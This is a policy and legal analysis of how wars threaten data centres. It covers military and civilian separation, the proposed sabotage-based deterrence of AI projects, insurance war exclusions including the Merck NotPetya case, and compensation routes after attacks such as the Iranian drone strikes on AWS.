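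States must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from enemy attacks, such as keeping military computing out of buildings that civilians rely on. According to *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026), the risks to civilians may depend on peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them. Once a war starts, the enemy may find a shared building before the army can move its systems out.

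Moffet and Travers want a firm duty of physical separation. They compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential area. Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) proposes separation as far as feasible, and strict compartments for military data and models where separation is not feasible. Software compartments would limit what an intruder could reach but would not help much against a drone, because an army and a hospital using the same data centre would still share its roof, pumps and power supply.

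Some military computing is already separate from civilian computing. Microsoft reserves cloud regions in Iowa and Northern Virginia for the Pentagon, and Amazon and Oracle have similar sites. Amazon also sells the Pentagon portable, self-contained data centres for remote locations. For cases where sharing is unavoidable, Just Security's March analysis suggests keeping military work away from buildings that host critical civilian data, such as health or banking records. That would be cheaper than moving all military work, and it would remove the worst combinations first.

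The most common objection is cost. Suppose an army needs 10 megawatts of AI computing in an ordinary month and 50 in a crisis. It can rent the extra 40 from a commercial cloud during the crisis. If it had to own all 50, four fifths of its chips would have no urgent work most of the time. Israel's military has said that big technology companies offer capabilities it could not otherwise get. Hickey and colleagues add that when a government buys an ordinary commercial service, the provider may be able to separate the government's work from other customers' only at the level of the user.

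A dedicated military site is also easier to find and lawful to attack. The Intercept notes that companies keep quiet about the exact locations of the Pentagon's sites for this reason, and compares them with nuclear missile silos, which drew Soviet targeting towards thinly populated parts of the United States. People living near a military data centre would have good reason to object, but if the army instead uses data centres that also serve hospitals, the danger moves to patients who never agreed to it. Commanders can also protect a dedicated site with thick walls and air defences, which would be impractical for every commercial building an army might rent.

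Separation protects civilians only if the enemy believes it is real and cares about the law. Iran threatened companies by name, which suggests that a certificate of civilian use would not have protected every AWS site. A certificate could still influence an attacker who worries about prosecution or the opinion of allies, and it would make a false claim of military use easier to disprove.

Foreign hosts have a further reason to want separation, because UNIDIR warns that armies may spread their computing across neutral countries, which could tempt an enemy to strike there. A government deciding whether to host another country's data should therefore ask whether any of it is military. Estonia's land register in Luxembourg is a much less attractive target than its army's drone software would be. A licence could require the operator to tell the host government in confidence about any military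 tenants, even if neither wanted to tell the public.

### A protected list

Some data centres could instead receive special legal protection, as hospitals do. According to Just Security's July article, there is currently no agreed list of protected civilian objects, and calling something "critical" or "essential" does not change its status. Moffet and Travers suggest that a data centre that runs a city's water system might be protected by the special rule on objects indispensable to civilians' survival. That rule covers things such as food and drinking water, so it is uncertain whether it applies to software.

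A 1999 protocol on cultural property lets states register important sites for enhanced protection if they declare that they will not use them for military purposes. A similar list could cover data centres that serve hospitals, water companies and emergency services. Registration would need inspections, since a state could register a campus and then secretly rent part of it to the army. Publishing the list would also help an enemy work out, by elimination, where the military sites were.

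The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, readable by computers, that would mark certain systems as belonging to hospitals or humanitarian organisations, much as a red cross marks an ambulance. The project had a prototype in July 2026. Hickey and colleagues say the emblem may not solve the problem of shared infrastructure. An emblem on a hospital's account can warn a hacker, but a drone pilot sees only the building, which may also contain an army's servers.

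Buzatu proposes that governments, companies and civil society jointly clarify how existing law applies to private clouds. The model is the Montreux Document of 2008, a non-binding text on private military companies. A similar document for clouds would be easier to agree on than a new treaty and could settle useful details, such as how an operator proves that a site has no military tenants. It could not give a data centre any protection beyond what existing law provides.

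### Deterrence by sabotage

One influential proposal depends on keeping some data centres vulnerable. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain decisive superiority through AI. If one state seemed close, others would sabotage its project. Each state expects this, which should deter it from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

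A rival would start by spying, then covertly corrupt training runs, then launch cyberattacks on the power or cooling, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear to each other, build large AI sites far from cities, and use inspections to avoid mistakes. They think MAIM describes a danger that already exists, and that governments can make the situation more stable.

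A norm against attacking AI data centres would undermine this threat. A state that promised never to touch its rivals' training campuses would have to break that promise to deter them, and rivals who believed the promise might build faster. Existing law is also a problem for MAIM. Training a powerful model is not an armed attack, so bombing the site in peacetime would almost certainly violate the UN Charter. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying it had to stop Iraq from building a weapon, the UN Security Council condemned the strike. A state also could not justify sabotage as a countermeasure, because no general rule of international law forbids the project being sabotaged.

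Critics doubt that the threat would work even if it were lawful. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), questions whether a rival could see a bid for dominance coming and reliably stop it. A nuclear missile launch is visible from space, but two training runs can look identical from outside even if one is for a much more dangerous system. False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose that one large run in fifty is a real bid for dominance, and that a rival's spies flag nine in ten of those bids and one in twenty of the other runs. If the rival sabotaged every flagged run, about 73 percent of its attacks would hit ordinary projects.

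Sabotage may also fail because a developer who expected it could keep copies of the weights elsewhere, spread the work across more sites and put some of those sites underground. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading and that threats of sabotage could make war more likely. Under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, possibly against a nuclear power, over something that has not yet hurt anyone.

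Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need certainty. A project with thousands of employees and huge power supplies is difficult to hide from spies, and a government may hold back if it thinks sabotage is likely. They suggest that the threshold for alarming rivals should be an attempt to hand AI research over to AI systems so that each generation quickly builds a better one. This threshold is more specific than "dominance", but it depends on what the software is doing, so satellite images of the campus would not be enough to show whether a project had crossed it.

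The attacks of 2026 are mixed evidence on whether the threat of physical attack deters states. Ukraine reached two Yandex sites that housed AI supercomputers, so the threat is credible against a large country with air defences. But Russia's attacks on data centres led Ukraine to attack some in return, and neither side appears to have deterred the other. Russia and Ukraine were already at war, so their behaviour is a limited guide to what two nuclear powers at peace would do. Those powers would have more to lose from a first strike, so they might avoid one, or they might escalate much further.

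Governments could reduce the conflict between MAIM and a protective norm by limiting the norm to sites that serve the public. The norm would not cover campuses that train the most advanced models, and developers would keep services for hospitals and banks off those campuses. But the same chips can often train a model in the morning and run one for a hospital in the afternoon, so a developer could add a few hospital customers to claim protection for the whole campus.

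A treaty that limited the most dangerous training would give the threat a better legal basis. Breaking the limit would be unlawful, and other parties could respond with proportionate countermeasures short of force, such as suspending their own duties under the treaty or under trade agreements. Under the treaty, inspectors could also visit the largest campuses to check what the chips were doing and who depended on them, so that other parties would not have to guess from satellite images.

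## Insurance, contracts and compensation after an attack

Most insurers do not cover war, and they have to pay or refuse a claim without waiting for an international court to decide who was behind an attack. Insurance contracts therefore already contain working rules of attribution, including who has to prove that a state was involved and what happens when no government names an attacker.

### The war exclusion

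Insurers can price cover for fires and burst pipes from past records because these events usually affect a few customers at a time. A war can damage thousands of insured buildings in a month, and past claims are little help in predicting when one will start. Insurers at Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cover, were already excluding war from ship policies in the eighteenth century.

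Whether the war exclusion applies often depends on who did the damage and for whom. In 2019 an American appeals court made insurers cover losses from Hamas rockets fired at Israel, because Hamas was not acting as a government. Insurers also lost a case over an airliner that hijackers blew up, but they won one over a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after an unidentified aircraft dropped a flare. The judge did not need to know whose aircraft it was, since the flare was clearly part of a military operation.

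### Merck and NotPetya

In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread through a hacked update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It infected about 10,000 computers at the drug company Merck within ninety seconds, and eventually more than 40,000. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil producer Rosneft.

Merck claimed $1.4 billion for losses from the NotPetya attack under property policies that covered corrupted data as well as physical damage. Some insurers settled, but eight continued to contest claims worth $699 million. Their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant had concluded with high confidence that the attack was very likely the work of people acting for Russia. Merck disputed this conclusion.

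Merck won at trial and again on appeal in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2023). The insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government act done out of ill will. The judges held that courts must read exclusions narrowly and that this one required military action. An attack on a company that supplied accounting software to civilian businesses did not qualify, whoever had launched it, so the judges did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible.

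The remaining insurers settled with Merck in January 2024, just before a hearing at the state's supreme court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential. The earlier ruling is a limited guide elsewhere. The law firm Simmons & Simmons thinks an English court might well have decided differently (*State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*, 2026). It adds that many insurers outside Lloyd's still use war exclusions close to a pre-Second World War wording, so similar disputes could recur.

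### Whose finding counts

Insurers at Lloyd's had started rewriting their cyber policies before Merck won at trial. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* dates from eleven days earlier, in November 2021. The association replaced it in January 2023 with *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, which comes in two versions. The table compares these clauses with one from the reinsurer Munich Re.

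| Clause | Whose finding of state involvement counts | If no government names anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, 2021 | Mainly the government of the country where the affected computers are | The insurer must prove it with other evidence |
| Lloyd's, 2023, version A | Any objectively reasonable evidence, which may include that government's finding | The insurer must still prove it |
| Lloyd's, 2023, version B | Not specified | Insurer and customer need another agreed method |
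| Munich Re, 2023 | The government of the country that the attack seriously harmed | The insurer may rely on a reasonable inference |

The 2021 clause could leave a victim without a payout for months. While the government was deciding who was responsible, the insurer could act on a reasonable inference that it was a state, and did not have to pay. The wait would end if the government took an "unreasonable length of time", which the clause did not define. The United States and Britain blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, more than seven months after the attack. Merck's infected computers were in many countries, so the findings of several governments could have counted.

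A government's finding is also an awkward test because companies may lose their insurance if their own government names a foreign state. The 2023 version A avoids the automatic wait, but the insurer then has to judge the evidence. Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber attack insurance exclusions*, a law firm's note on the earlier clauses, questions how an insurer would be qualified to do this when hackers plant false clues. The Geneva Association, an insurance research group, has proposed an industry-wide process with common steps and checklists.

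Version B needs Lloyd's agreement because Lloyd's rules require policies to address attribution, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023).

According to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023), the most commonly used exclusion applies to a state-backed attack outside a war only if the attack has a "major detrimental impact" on a country's security or on its functioning, through the loss of an essential service such as banking or health care. The pump attack in Ohio interrupted services at 14 hospitals and nine banks for about three days. That would probably not meet the threshold, so the insurer would have to pay even if a foreign state was responsible. A broader Lloyd's clause excludes every state cyber operation, so the victim would receive nothing in that case.

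Under that broader clause, the insurer might win with fairly weak evidence, such as the account of the pump attack that was only 53 percent likely to be right. A party in an ordinary English or American civil case generally needs to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true.

Lloyd's has since tightened its rules in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), which barred its insurers from selling cyber policies without a compliant clause from July 2024. From January 2025, they could insure cyber attacks that form part of a conventional war only through separate, explicit cover. Simmons & Simmons notes that the new clauses are largely untested. It suggests that an insurer could pay for the emergency response first and reserve the right to dispute the rest. This would be sensible for a hospital that needs engineers the same day.

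### The drones in the Gulf

The Iranian strikes on AWS are a much easier case. Iran publicly claimed responsibility, and its own armed forces used physical weapons, so the strikes would probably count as warlike even under the narrow reading in the Merck case. The exclusion would apply whether or not the strikes were lawful.

A cyber policy with the 2023 Lloyd's clause would not help much either, because the clause excludes losses arising "directly or indirectly" from a war. If a cyber operation seriously harms a country, the clause makes an exception for computers outside that country, but not for war losses. A company with no business in the Gulf could lose its cover because its cloud work happened to run there.

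Insurers would find it harder to apply a war exclusion to an unclaimed attack. If drones hit an American data centre and nobody could tell whether a state or a criminal gang had sent them, the insurer might be unable to prove that the exclusion applied. The policyholder could therefore be better off financially if the attacker was never identified.

### One loss and four parties

Suppose a state's drone destroys a data hall in the Gulf. The building's owner loses $200 million, and the cloud company that rents the hall loses $500 million of chips. A bank that pays the cloud company $400,000 a month loses $8 million because it can't process payments for three days. Only the building's owner has war-risk insurance, which covers up to $150 million.

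| Party | Loss or payment | Gets back | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $8 million | $0.4 million, if the cloud company refunds a month's fee | $7.6 million |
| Cloud company | $500 million of chips and a $0.4 million refund | Nothing | $500.4 million |
| Building's owner | $200 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| War-risk insurers | $150 million | Probably nothing | $150 million |

Insurance covers $150 million of the $708 million total, leaving $558 million uninsured. The bank's customers may have losses of their own, such as a missed house purchase, and probably nobody would compensate them.

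The bank recovers so little because cloud companies usually compensate for outages with service credits, which are discounts based on the customer's bill. Even a full month's credit covers only 5 percent of this bank's loss. The contract may also exclude credits for events outside the provider's control.

Amazon nevertheless waived a month's charges in both damaged regions, which Network World's *Amazon waives entire month's AWS charges after Iranian drone attack* (2026) called highly unusual. It later suspended billing in the UAE region while it restored services, according to heise online's *After drone attack*. Yahoo Finance's *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers* relays a Forbes report that the credits cost about $150 million and says insurance did not cover the damage. If the figure is right, it equals about seven hours of AWS's third-quarter revenue. A small cloud company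 might not be able to afford to waive a month's charges.

A provider that refuses to pay will probably rely on force majeure, a contract term that excuses a party when an extraordinary event prevents it from performing. Hickey and colleagues explain that a clause listing war is safer for the provider than one that refers only to unforeseeable events, because a customer can argue that war in the region was foreseeable. Some American government contracts require essential services to continue even in a crisis.

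Abuwasel expects Gulf courts to be strict with providers. In 2017, Dubai courts ruled against an aviation company that had cancelled a charter flight when Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. The company had signed the contract after the war began, so the courts considered the disruption foreseeable. Abuwasel concludes that cloud companies without a specific clause on military disruption will have to refund their customers.

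This is plausible for contracts signed after March 2026 but less certain for older ones, which may also be subject to another country's law. A refund would not cover the bank's lost business anyway. A bank that depends on one cloud provider would have to negotiate higher compensation beforehand, and the provider would charge more for it.

The building's owner has the best protection in the example because it bought the right policy. S&P Global reported in March that property damage from the Gulf attacks would lead to claims under political violence and war-on-land policies. The owner still needs to check whether its policy covers lost rent as well as the building, since its lender will expect repayments during rebuilding.

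### What happened to Gulf insurance prices

War-risk cover is hardest to buy when demand for it is highest. *PRI market pauses accepting new Gulf political violence risks* (Abbott, 2026) reported on 4 March, three days after the strikes on AWS, that underwriters had stopped taking on new political violence risks in key Gulf states. A developer that had waited until the war began would have struggled to get this cover for a new campus there.

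The clearest published prices for war-risk cover are for ships. Middle East Insurance Review's *War triggers war-risk policy cancellations and premium rates surges* (2026) reported that the cost of cover in the Gulf was about to rise from around 0.25 percent of a ship's replacement value to 0.375 percent, or from $250,000 to $375,000 for a $100 million ship. These rates do not carry over to data centres, which cannot be moved out of danger as ships can.

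Reports differ on whether insurance cover for ships disappeared. Insurance Business' *War-risk withdrawals and rate hikes pressure Gulf reinsurance market* reports that S&P Global found cover was nearly impossible to buy for owners planning to cross the Strait of Hormuz, while the Lloyd's Market Association maintained that it was still available at a higher price. The difference matters for public policy because a high price may accurately reflect the danger.

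By June the law firm Browne Jacobson was warning in *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record* (2026) that the total could exceed any previous loss of this kind. Insurers have also become wary of data centres for other reasons. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* that the broker Howden found war, natural disaster and liability risks clustering in ways that individual insurance programmes miss.

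### Suing the attacker or the host state

An owner who sues the attacking state is unlikely to be paid. Abuwasel cites a 1923 arbitration over telegraph cables that the US Navy cut during the Spanish-American War. The British company that owned them received nothing, because the tribunal treated the cutting as a legitimate act of war. The precedent is weaker if Iran's strikes were unlawful, but the owner would still have to overcome Iran's immunity in foreign courts and find assets to seize. Iraq paid about $52 billion for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, through a commission that the UN Security Council created. Iran is unlikely to face the same demand while Russia and China can veto it.

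An investor may have a better claim against the state that hosted the data centre. Investment treaties let foreign companies take a state to international arbitration, and many require it to give their investments "full protection and security". This means taking reasonable care to protect the investment, so a state does not breach the duty merely because an attack succeeds.

In 1990 a tribunal ordered Sri Lanka to pay for a shrimp farm destroyed during an operation against rebels, because the government had not taken reasonable precautions. The investor claimed about $8 million and received $460,000. In 2017 another tribunal found that Egypt had done too little to protect a gas pipeline after repeated attacks. Amazon could use that reasoning to argue that Bahrain should have expected further strikes after the first one in March. Bahrain could reply that no reasonable effort would have stopped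 the cruise missiles that reportedly hit the site in July.

Investment treaties often have a separate clause on war losses. Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* examines this clause in the 1999 treaty between the United States and Bahrain. Bahrain must compensate an American investor if its own forces requisition the investor's property or destroy it without military necessity. If an enemy causes the damage, Bahrain only has to treat the investor as well as it treats Bahraini and other foreign companies. For example, if Bahrain paid a local bank for a bombed office, Amazon could demand comparable treatment.

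The article concludes that Bahrain does not automatically owe Amazon anything for the Iranian strikes. American treaties of that period usually also promise full protection and security, which could give Amazon a second argument. The United States and the UAE have no investment treaty, so Amazon would have no treaty claim there unless it had invested through a subsidiary in a country that has one with the UAE.

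Winning would still be difficult. Arbitrators would have to decide whether a government at war should have moved an air defence battery from a port or a power station to a data centre. They may be reluctant to second-guess that choice, and Hickey and colleagues warn that exceptions for national security may block the claim. A company that wants permission to build more data centres in the country may also decide not to sue.

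### Should governments insure AI sites?

Governments already share some risks that are too large for private insurers. Under the American terrorism scheme, created after the attacks of September 2001, the government pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above a deductible, up to an overall limit. Britain's Pool Re collects premiums from insurers and has a Treasury guarantee. American nuclear operators buy private insurance and must contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than their insurance covers.

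None of these would be much use after an attack like Iran's, because all three exclude war. The American terrorism scheme also has an attribution problem, because it pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism. The secretary never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. A closer precedent is Britain's War Damage Act of 1941, which made property owners contribute to a compensation scheme for bombed buildings.

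The argument for a public backstop is that one AI campus can hold more value than private insurers want to risk in one place. *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) describes sceptical insurers as the latest obstacle for developers. If lenders insist on war cover that nobody sells, developers may be unable to build even reasonably safe sites. A government can also borrow enough to pay for several destroyed campuses at once.

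The strongest objection is that cheap public insurance would encourage companies to build in dangerous places. Suppose a campus with $40 billion of chips has a 1 percent chance each year of total destruction in one country and almost none in another. The expected loss in the riskier country is $400 million a year. If land and power there are $250 million a year cheaper, the developer should choose the safer country. But if the public covers 80 percent of any loss without charge, the developer's expected loss falls to $80 million a year, and the riskier site becomes more profitable. Taxpayers would bear the other $320 million of expected loss each year.

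A premium that reflected the risk would remove this incentive, although officials would find the 1 percent as hard to estimate as insurers do. Officials could also require a large deductible, distance from military bases, and backups in another country. Hyperscalers need less help because they can bear losses that would ruin a smaller company, and a government would struggle to justify making its taxpayers insure Amazon's chips abroad.

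A smaller scheme would probably be easier to justify. American nuclear rules compensate people harmed by an accident and leave operators to insure their own reactors. A similar fund for AI data centres could collect a fee from operators and make fixed payments to hospitals, payment systems and other essential users after a long outage. It could pay whether the cause was a drone, a hacker or a faulty update, so a hospital would not have to wait for anyone to identify the attacker.
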